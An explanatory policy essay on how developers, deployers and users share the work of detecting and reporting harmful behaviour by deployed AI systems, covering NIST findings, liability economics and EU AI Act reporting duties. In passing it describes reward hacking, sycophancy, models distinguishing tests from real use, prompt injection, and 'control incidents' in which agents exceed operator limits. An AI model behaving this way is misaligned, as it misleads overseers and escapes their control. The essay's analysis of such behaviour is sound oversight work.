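# Who should detect and report harmful behaviour by AI systems: developers, deployers or users

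## Who is involved when a deployed AI system misbehaves

A deployed AI system is one that people already rely on, such as a chatbot on a bank's website, a program that drafts letters for a hospital, or a coding assistant with access to a company's files. Companies test these systems before release, but the tests miss some problems. When a system in use does something harmful, someone has to notice, work out that the system is at fault, tell a person who can act, and make sure the fault is fixed. Who should do this is unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers, and lists "who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question.

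### The parties and what each can see

The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that trains a model or sells an AI system under its own name. The deployer, such as a clinic or a bank, uses the system under its own authority. The user types the request or supervises an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running code or filling in forms. An affected third party is harmed by a system it neither built nor chose to use. Outside researchers test systems for faults. Authorities are the regulators and other public bodies that the others may have to answer to.

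One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a person uses a chatbot on the developer's own website. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observe that most model developers currently sell directly to users in this way. They think more intermediary firms may emerge, each combining models from several developers.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs across many customers and count how often a certain kind of answer appears, but it sees very little of what happens afterwards. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research saying that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information back. Privacy law and promises to business customers can stop the deployer from sharing it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers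 that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may have no logs of those copies.

A deployer such as a clinic hears complaints, holds the patient files and can find out whether a bad answer hurt anyone, but only among its own patients. It can't look inside the model, and it doesn't know whether other clinics have had the same problem. It may not even know which AI systems its staff use, since some of them put work questions to a chatbot through a personal account, a problem that participants in the NIST workshops raised.

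A user sees only one conversation, so she has nothing to compare it with. But she knows what she meant by her question, and the developer cannot be sure of that. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool the developer Anthropic uses to analyse conversations in bulk, cannot determine what a user intended.

Third parties usually see only the damage and often don't know that an AI system was involved. Organisations with good records are a partial exception. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that developers can see what their agents said or called, but only the organisation that receives those calls can see what they did. His company has an interest in selling protection to such organisations, but his technical point is sound because the computer that receives a command keeps its own log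 of it.

Outside researchers can look for faults before anyone gets hurt, and Wei and Heim expect that some faults will be found only by such experts. These researchers mostly work without the developer's logs. Authorities could in principle compare cases across companies, but they depend on others to send them the cases.

### One case in five steps

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a large developer's model, and the clinic has loaded its own leaflets into it. A mother asks how much fever syrup to give her four-year-old. The syrup comes in two strengths, the stronger with twice as much of the drug in each millilitre. The chatbot returns a volume that suits the weaker syrup and doesn't ask which bottle she has. She has the stronger one, and for two days the child gets double the intended amount, which at that rate is dangerous. (The case is invented.)

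The mother doesn't notice that anything is wrong, because the chatbot's answer reads like any other. The clinic and the developer have no reason to open this conversation, which looks like thousands of others in their logs. On the third day, a doctor in an emergency department notices that the child is sick, but she has never heard of the chatbot.

Even then, people can easily fail to recognise the fault. The doctor may conclude that the mother measured badly. To see a fault in the chatbot, somebody has to compare its answer with the correct one, and Rao and colleagues report that reliable reference answers for systems in use are often late, expensive or missing. The clinic's pharmacist could supply one in a minute if somebody showed her the conversation. Other faults spread harm across thousands of people, with too little in any single case to stand out. The developer could probably find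 those more easily in its pooled logs than a pharmacist could from individual conversations.

Once the pharmacist has seen the error, she has to trace it to a system and preferably to a part of one. The model may tend to answer without asking clarifying questions, or the clinic's leaflet may describe only the weaker syrup. The natural check is to ask the chatbot the same question again, but the second answer may be fine, since the same input can produce different outputs. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop named this as an obstacle to investigating AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Attribution therefore depends on records of the exact conversation, the version of the model on that day, and the leaflets loaded at the time. The clinic has some of these records and the developer has others.

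Once the mother suspects the chatbot, she will most likely call the clinic, which then has to decide whether to tell the developer, an authority or both. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products in which 81% of people with a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. (Respondents could evidently name more than one.) The poll wasn't about AI, but if the habit carries over, most reports will go to deployers, and developers will largely depend on deployers to pass them on. All of these steps might be called reporting, but NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, reserves "incident reporting" for a formal notice to a designated authority. It uses "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge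 among companies, researchers and governments.

One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues did not know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others doubted that users would report much, because people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. These remarks come from organisers' notes of anonymous discussions, so they show what practitioners complain about but not how common these problems are.

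The last step is correcting the fault, and the parties can do very different things about it. The clinic can protect its own patients by switching the chatbot off within the hour or instructing it to ask about the bottle. Only the developer can change the model for every other clinic that uses it, and even the developer can't recall the copies if the model's weights are public. Someone should also find the other families who got the same answer last week, which requires the clinic's logs and someone with time to read them.

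### Why some faults appear only in use

If the leaflet was wrong, the clinic can fix the error by correcting the leaflet. The error may also come from how the developer trained the model, in which case there is no faulty line of code to find.

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The system repeatedly picks a piece using those probabilities until it has an answer. An agent's actions work the same way, since a command to a computer is also text. The model's weights determine the probabilities, and training sets the weights. Developers first train the model on a huge body of existing writing. Many then add reinforcement training, in which, roughly, the model makes several attempts at a task and a scorer gives each attempt a number. The scorer may be a person, an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) or a second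 model that imitates human ratings. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. For example, if four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and a common version of the method makes the actions in the two attempts above the average more likely and those in the other two less likely. The program repeats this process with a great many new tasks.

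The developer has supplied a score here rather than a description of good behaviour. Training makes whatever raises the score more likely, including behaviour nobody thought of. A coding model whose programs have to pass a fixed set of tests can get full marks with a program that just prints the expected answers. Suppose the clinic chatbot's raters gave slightly better marks to a direct number than to a question back. Training would then make direct numbers more common. That would serve patients better for most questions, but it could also lead the chatbot to skip the question about the bottle without anyone having decided that it should. A real example is sycophancy, meaning answers that match what the user already believes at the expense of the truth, which Rao and colleagues list among the problems that have come up after release. Raters who like agreement are a plausible cause.

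Tests miss some of this behaviour partly because it is rare. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000, but it will appear about a hundred times in a million real ones. Tests also differ from the setting where the model is used. The developer tested the model without this clinic's leaflets or the two bottles in the cupboard. Rao and colleagues add that researchers have found models that can distinguish a test from real use, which raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in the two. Testing is still useful, and developers remove many faults by scoring more carefully, but some faults will first appear in front of a user, and someone has to be in a position to see them.

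### Incident, near miss, flaw and control incident

A flaw is a reproducible fault in a system that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. The chatbot gives a volume without asking about the strength, which was a flaw even before any child fell ill. Because outputs vary, a fault can be reproducible without appearing on every try. A wrong answer in three tries out of a hundred is reproducible enough if measuring again gives much the same result.

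An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour led to harm, or to a breach that some rule counts as reportable. The child's overdose is an incident. If the grandmother had read the label and stopped the mother, it would have been a near miss, which is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

Published definitions of an "AI incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm in *Name it to tame it*, whether to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes an event that is only potentially harmful as an "AI hazard". Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, so two databases of "AI incidents" may be counting quite different things. The choice can change a total enormously. Wei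 and Heim cite one hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. These figures are far apart and both come from outside AI, so neither ratio should be applied to AI incidents.

A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. The term comes from voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026, which Frances Green, a lawyer, summarises in the National Law Review. (The agencies write "SI control incident", for "super intelligence", because an executive order has them use that phrase instead of "AI", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) The AI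 system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both if an agent breaks into somebody else's network.

The chatbot that gave the wrong dose was doing the job the clinic gave it, but doing it badly, so its error is not a control incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through a wrong output. If the clinic instead ran an agent that was only permitted to book appointments, and the agent began changing prescriptions, that would be a control incident even if every new prescription were correct.

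The definition also excludes actions prompted by an attacker. Someone can plant text on a web page so that an agent reading the page treats the text as a command, which is known as prompt injection. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. The Mitiga executive, in TechRadar, calls this exclusion a blind spot, and he has a point about victims, since the intrusion looks the same to them whoever prompted it. The distinction is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether its own agent went beyond its task.

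All four terms concern faults in systems. People also disagree about whether a company that runs a chatbot should call the police when it learns that a user is planning to hurt someone. That is a separate question because the danger comes from the user, the system may be working as intended, and the dispute is largely about confidentiality and surveillance.

### Four positions on who should carry the work

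The developer-first position puts the main duty on the company that built the model, because it makes the early design decisions and knows things about the system that deployers and users cannot know. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found good reasons for this view in the public comments it had collected.

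They also found good reasons for holding deployers responsible first. On this view, the organisation that deploys a system should answer for what the system does, because it decides where and on whom the system is used. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the agency that regulators should focus on deployers rather than developers.

User vigilance means that the person who reads the answer or approves the agent's next action is responsible for checking it. That person is the last to see the output before it takes effect. Many chatbot providers reflect this idea in a small notice under the chat, where they ask people to verify important information.

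Those who favour a shared duty think responsibility should cover a system's whole life, with each party responsible for the part it controls. NTIA officials agreed. They wanted developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to tell developers how they have changed it and what it has done in use.

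## Theoretical arguments for placing the duty on developers, deployers or users

Each of these positions depends on a claim about who can most easily detect and report harmful behaviour. Economists who study law can compare such claims using tools they developed for car crashes, pollution and faulty products.

### The cheapest avoider, and accidents both sides can prevent

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) defended a test of liability that draws on this idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. Suppose a clinic that uses an AI system could have prevented a patient's overdose by spending ten minutes on its leaflet, while the system's developer would have had to retrain a model. By this reasoning the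 clinic should pay, because a clinic that expects to pay will spend the ten minutes. But it first has to find out that the leaflet is a problem, and with AI systems that may well cost more than the fix.

Often more than one party can help prevent harm. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard model of such cases. The injurer spends x on care and the victim spends y. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more, and an accident causes harm h. The best outcome for society is the one with the lowest x + y + p(x, y)h.

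In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's developer is the injurer and its user is the victim. A wrong dose does $10,000 of harm, and without precautions the chance of one is 10%, so the expected harm is $1,000. If only the user takes care, by spending $50 worth of time checking labels, the chance falls to 6% and the total cost of expected harm and precautions is $650. If only the developer takes care, by spending $100 to make the chatbot ask about the bottle, the chance falls to 4% and the total is $500. If both take care, the chance falls to 1% and the total is $250. The developer is the better choice if only one of them can have the duty, but the total is then twice what it would be if both took care.

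If the developer has to compensate every victim in full, the user has no financial reason to check anything, and the total stays at $500. A parent still has other reasons to check, since money doesn't make up for a sick child. The law usually deals with this problem by denying compensation to careless victims. A user who skips the $50 check then faces an expected loss of $400, so she does the check. The developer must still compensate careful victims, so it spends its $100. In the model, making the developer pay only when it was careless has the same result. Shavell notes that courts need to know the right level of care for at least one party, which in general means knowing how p depends on x and y. Courts have very little experience with chatbots, compared with a century of car crash cases.

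The model also assumes that the two sides are strangers rather than buyer and seller. Shavell adds that if customers knew products' risks perfectly, they would pay less for risky ones, and sellers would then take care even without liability. Chatbot users rarely know how often the answers are wrong, and third parties aren't customers, so this pressure is probably weak here.

### Detecting and reporting have different costs

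Detection and reporting are separate precautions, and the party that can do one most easily may find the other difficult. A mother with the bottle in her hand can see within seconds that the chatbot's advice doesn't match it. To report the mismatch, she has to work out who runs the chatbot, save the conversation and explain the problem, mostly for the benefit of other families. The clinic could forward the conversation to the developer in a few minutes, with the leaflet attached, but it wouldn't have noticed the problem without her. It might therefore be sensible for her only to press a button and for the clinic to write the report.

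Shavell describes a similar gap for lawsuits. A victim compares her own legal costs with the money she might win, but the public benefits when the threat of a suit makes others careful. If the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, even if a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would have prevented it. Small AI errors spread over many users seem to pose much the same problem, so there will probably be too few voluntary reports.

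### A worked example of detection

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 100, are harmful. Users recognise 30% of the harmful conversations and report 5% of those they recognise, so each day they recognise 30 and report an average of 1.5.

The developer also runs an automatic monitor that catches 60% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It finds 60 of the 100 harmful conversations but also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 84 is correct. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 50 people working eight-hour days. If someone pays for those reviewers, the monitor detects 40 times as many harmful conversations as the users report.

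Adding user reports to the monitor seems to gain almost nothing. If users and the monitor make mistakes independently, the monitor has already flagged 0.9 of the 1.5 conversations that users report, so the total rises only from 60 to 60.6. It would rise to 72 if users reported everything they recognised, so most of what they recognise goes unreported.

The larger gain comes from what a report contains. Suppose 20 of the 40 conversations the monitor misses each day involve the same syrup error. At the users' rate, one of them will produce a report about every three days. Once somebody at the developer has read that report and understood it, the developer can search its logs for the same error and add a check. If the check works, the monitor goes from 60 to 80 a day. User reports are a poor way of counting harmful conversations, but they can still be a good way of learning what to look for.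 (The example is generous to users in one respect, because it leaves out their mistaken complaints, which someone also has to read.)

All of this assumes that the harm is visible in the text. Suppose instead that all 100 harmful conversations are like the mother's, where the answer is dangerous only because of the bottle in the cupboard. The monitor can't tell them from harmless ones, so it flags both at a rate of 0.5%, which gives half a true flag a day among 5,000 false ones. If users still recognise and report harm at the same rates, their 1.5 reports are now the better source. A clinic or hospital that sees which patients fall ill and asks where the dose came from would be better still. The developer can therefore most easily detect abusive language or forbidden commands, which show in its logs, but the deployer probably can more easily detect wrong advice that depends on the patient.

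### The case for users and deployers

The most familiar argument for placing the duty on deployers or users is that they know the context in which a system is used. Deployers choose where it runs and may fine-tune it (train it further on their own material). According to NTIA, fine-tuning can reduce a system's dangers or make them worse. People also use systems in ways the developer never intended, and a developer can hardly write a check for a use it hasn't imagined.

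Liability also affects how much people use a system and for what. Shavell separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A careful driver can still drive too much, and a clinic can run its chatbot carefully but use it for dosing questions when it should have limited it to questions about opening hours. If the developer paid for every accident, the clinic would have little reason to hold back. A developer that never paid would have little reason to limit what it sells and to whom. Shavell concludes that none of the liability rules he considers leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each side to bear the full loss.

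Privacy seems to deserve more weight than it usually gets in this debate. The monitor in the example has to process all one million conversations to find the 60 harmful ones, and the developer's staff then open about 5,000 harmless ones a day. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A user who reports a problem reveals only the conversation she picks, and a clinic that reads its own chatbot's logs learns little that its patients wouldn't tell it anyway. The privacy argument is strong for medical advice but weaker for an agent's commands, since a monitor can often check for a forbidden action without reading anything private.

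### Many hands and the nearest human

These arguments show that users and deployers know things the developer doesn't, but not that anyone will act on that knowledge. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. In the syrup case, the developer's raters may have preferred direct answers, someone at the clinic loaded an incomplete leaflet, a manager bought the chatbot, and the mother didn't compare the label. Each can truthfully say that the harm also depended on what the others did.

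Thompson thinks individuals are excused too easily in such cases. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because everyone involved could use it. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it isn't negligent, and he expects executives to foresee the kinds of mistake that are likely, even if they can't foresee the particular one. By that standard, ignorance doesn't excuse a clinic that never reads its chatbot's logs. But Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than its members are individually to blame for. He therefore proposes appointing named overseers in advance to watch for defects in the organisation and correct them or recommend changes. They should be independent and well informed, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because insiders know the most. A developer's own safety team is well informed but lacks independence, while outside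 researchers are independent but know less about the system.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the many-hands problem to computing in 1996 and listed three further barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning. The three barriers are that software makers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it in their terms of service. A notice telling users to verify important information comes close to such a disclaimer when they have no means of verifying it. The paper also draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argues that accountability exists only when someone must explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. A feedback button doesn't meet this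 condition if nobody has to respond to what users report.

The problem of many hands applies at least as much to sharing the duty among developers, deployers and users as to relying on users to be vigilant, because each party can easily leave a shared duty to the others. Sharing can work only if each task is assigned to a named party.

Another difficulty with relying on user vigilance is that, as Elish (2019) observes in *Moral Crumple Zones*, blame for an accident with an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. In her "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

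One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and four minutes and twenty seconds later the plane hit the ocean. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault, and attention turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. US investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's system was driving.

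Elish chose these cases to illustrate a concept, so they can't show how often it happens. She studies public blame, mostly in the United States, rather than court judgments. The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and she grants that automation has made flying much safer overall. She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software error gave patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer took the blame, partly because months of inquiry came before the publicity and the technicians could not see the fault. Still, her argument implies that a user who approves an agent's actions from one-line summaries can fairly be held responsible only for what those summaries let her see and stop. Experiments are needed to find out how much people catch even with better information.

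### Why a developer may prefer not to look

These arguments might suggest giving the developer the duty and making it pay for any harm that results. Shavell gives the standard formula for damages when injurers often escape liability. If an injurer pays in only a fraction q of cases, damages should be h/q, where h is the harm, so that the expected payment equals the harm. In the chatbot example, if only the conversations that users report lead to payment, q is 1.5% and damages should be about 67 times the harm.

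However, the developer can change q by monitoring for harmful behaviour. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) makes this argument about companies and crimes by their employees. Monitoring staff prevents some crimes but exposes more of the rest, and the company may have to pay for each. If the additional penalties exceed the savings from prevention, the company does better by not monitoring.

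Here is an invented version for AI. A developer's system causes 100 harms a year, of $100,000 each. Without monitoring, outsiders trace 5 of them to the developer. A monitor costs $300,000 a year and leads to repairs that prevent 40 of the harms. Of the remaining 60, 24 come to light, because the law requires the developer to report what it finds. The monitor prevents $4 million of harm and is plainly worth having. Whether the developer buys it depends on the penalty for each harm that comes to light:

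| Penalty per known harm | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost with monitoring and reporting | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for everyone | $0.5 million | $2.7 million | Not looking |
| $3 million for everyone | $15 million | $72.3 million | Not looking |
| $3 million, cut to $250,000 for firms that monitor and report | $15 million | $6.3 million | Looking |
| $3 million, cut to nothing for firms that monitor and report | $15 million | $0.3 million | Looking |

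Raising the penalty for everyone weakens the developer's incentive to monitor, because anything it finds could then expose it to a larger penalty. Hamdani and Klement similarly show that harsh penalties on an entire professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage monitoring.

One remedy is a duty to monitor that applies whether or not anything goes wrong. In the first row, a fine of more than $2.2 million for each year without a monitor would be enough. The duty works only if a regulator can distinguish a serious monitor from one the developer has set to find very little.

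The other remedy is to reduce penalties for firms that report themselves. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, recommend combining the two, with high penalties that fall for firms that monitor, investigate and report. They insist that even a firm that does everything right should pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example that is $100,000 divided by 0.4, or $250,000, and 24 such payments total $6 million, the harm done by the remaining 60 events. With full immunity the developer would monitor but have no financial reason to care about those 60. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some kind of privilege for companies' environmental audits, and some states gave immunity for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected itself. Federal sentencing guidelines had reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes since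 1991. Arlen and Kraakman thought both schemes gave companies poor incentives to monitor and report.

Their theory is mainly about employees who commit deliberate wrongs and fear punishment. An AI model isn't an employee, and the threat of exposure doesn't influence its behaviour in the same way. The part about finding and repairing faults still applies to AI, where the incentive not to look for them seems just as real. Proposals for safe harbours in AI rest on much the same reasoning.

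### Who reads the reports

Better incentives would produce more reports, and somebody would then have to choose which to read. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisor who can handle about half of the incoming work. Each month, on average, 25 reports arrive from online communities of users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. The program gives each report random values for handling effort, accessibility (how easily people run into the problem, from 0 to 1) and potential damage. The report's priority is log(1 + accessibility × damage).

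The simulation compared four ways of choosing which reports to handle: by order of arrival, at random, by priority, and by priority with a bonus for covering different types of risk. Over 100 runs of each, the average potential damage of the handled reports, in arbitrary units, was 559 with priority and 458 with the diversity bonus, compared with 181 by order of arrival and 205 at random. Both priority policies handled relatively more reports from experts and public testing and fewer from ordinary users.

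Cebrian and colleagues then had each source report more if the supervisor handled a larger share of its reports than the source expected, and less if the share was smaller. Expert reporting grew and community reporting declined. Security problems became rarer, while problems with user experience and content moderation came back.

These results follow largely from the simulation's inputs. The simulation scales damage by 100 for community reports and by 500 for expert ones. A community report with accessibility 0.7 and damage 100 scores about 4.3, and an expert report with accessibility 0.3 and damage 500 scores about 5.0. Expert reports tend to go first because the simulation assumes that experts find worse problems. It also assumes that a typical expert report takes more than four times as much effort as a community report, so a supervisor who ranked reports by priority per hour of work would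 take the community reports first. The decline in community reporting comes from an assumed rule about how people respond to neglect. That rule is plausible, but a simulation can't show that real users behave this way, or how strongly.

Cebrian and colleagues also ran the method on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that earlier work had classed as toxic. Nobody had reported these conversations to a supervisor. They used a program's toxicity score as a proxy for damage and the number of turns as a proxy for accessibility, so the exercise tests the sorting method on new numbers but provides little evidence about whose reports are worth more. Because the sample included only conversations classed as toxic, it would have left out a polite one about fever syrup.

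## What current laws require of each party

Laws in the European Union and a few American states already assign some of the work of detecting and reporting harmful AI behaviour. They specify who must act and how quickly, but they don't show whether anyone complies, and several of the duties don't apply yet.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most reporting duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Many medical devices fall into this second group. A general chatbot normally falls outside both annexes.

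Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss is therefore not a serious incident.

The reach of "indirectly" is partly a matter of interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for comment in September 2025, includes the case of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because a system misread a scan. Elsewhere the Commission reads the definition narrowly. A breach of rights counts only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, infrastructure needs rebuilding or patient records are lost for good. A week-long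 outage of a hospital's systems would apparently not qualify if staff restored everything and no patient was seriously harmed.

The Commission also proposes to leave out harm that comes from wrong and unexpected use, or from users' unexpected errors, though misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee still counts. The exclusion seems risky because a provider would have a reason to decide that the nurse made an unexpected error, much as blame falls on the nearest human in Elish's cases, and would decide this before any authority had seen the case.

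Deployers have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out in full. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The clinic's pharmacist would need those logs to trace a wrong dose to a system.

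Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to report in two situations. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) "without undue delay", and stop using the system. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so it covers some flaws and near misses that don't count as serious incidents. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform "first the provider", and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

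The provider's work begins earlier, because Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, including data that deployers supply. Economic theory suggests this kind of standing duty for companies that would rather not look for problems. The duty's strength depends on what a monitoring plan must contain, and EU lawmakers recently loosened those requirements by removing the Commission's power to impose a binding template. They instead asked the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

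Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider must do this as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. Shorter limits apply to deaths and infrastructure failures. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified.

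All of these periods start when the reporting party becomes aware of the incident. A provider that hasn't heard about an overdose can't be late in reporting it, so the deadlines limit how long a provider can take to report an incident but don't directly limit how long it takes to detect one. Only the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72 address detection, and neither article sets a deadline in days.

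### Should the provider hear before the authority?

One criticism of the order of notification in Article 26(5) is that the provider learns of the harm before anyone who could check its account of what happened. The provider has a commercial interest in concluding that the hospital was at fault, and a hospital that relies on the provider for support may be slow to contradict it. Arlen's argument about companies that pay for whatever comes to light also applies, since advance notice gives such a company time to influence what is recorded. A busy deployer may also wrongly assume that telling the provider fulfils its duty.

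One reason for telling the provider first is that, if the same fault is present in 200 hospitals, normally only the provider can correct it in all of them. An hour's delay in reaching the provider could therefore do more harm than an hour's delay in reaching a regulator that has a week to act. The provider also holds technical records that help show whether the system caused the harm, so the authority should then get one informed report rather than several guesses. American medical device law takes a similar approach. It requires hospitals to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, and deaths to both the manufacturer and the federal regulator.

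The order also delays the authority less than it first appears, because both notices are due immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider can't be reached, the deployer takes over its duties under Article 73, and the Commission would treat 24 hours without an answer as enough. Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. This rule protects some of the evidence and should delay an urgent repair only until the provider has sent a notice.

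Requiring deployers to tell the provider before the authority seems tolerable with the 24-hour limit in place. A hospital could email the provider and forward the message to the authority a minute later. Still, it is hard to see what would be lost if deployers told both at once, and Article 26(5) itself sets no order when a system merely presents a risk. The case against the order would be much stronger if the Commission dropped the 24-hour limit from its final guidance, because "immediately" would then have no specific deadline.

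### What is in force after the 2026 amendments

This dispute is largely hypothetical for now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed rules include the deployer duties in Article 26, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* already shows the new dates.

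Articles 72, 73 and 85 are not on the list of postponed provisions, so they apply from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that it has nothing to report before then. The amending regulation doesn't state this explicitly, but it seems a more natural reading than one in which providers of high-risk systems must already report serious incidents.

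Many systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals, which explain how lawmakers understood the text, extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A dosing tool first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years with no duty to report under Article 73, as long as nobody redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

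The guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The European Commission was supposed to issue it by 2 August 2025 but instead took comments on a draft until 7 November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the Commission had still not published a final version in late July 2026. The 24-hour limit and the narrow reading of "fundamental rights" are therefore still proposals. The Forum adds that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would receive some of these reports.

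### General-purpose models and the AI Office

The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55(1)(c), the developer must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office in the Commission and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

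Article 55 contains no number of days. The number comes from Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines, which are close to those for high-risk systems:

| What the incident led to | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Developer of a systemic-risk model (Code of Practice) |
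|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" across several member states | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

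A developer that follows the Code also sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer also looks for incidents in outside sources, including news reports and research papers, and tells users and other third parties how to report them. This is the closest EU rules come to organising user reports about ordinary chatbots.

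The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for systems and fits models less well, because a model can behave dangerously without causing any of the listed harms. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that when OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

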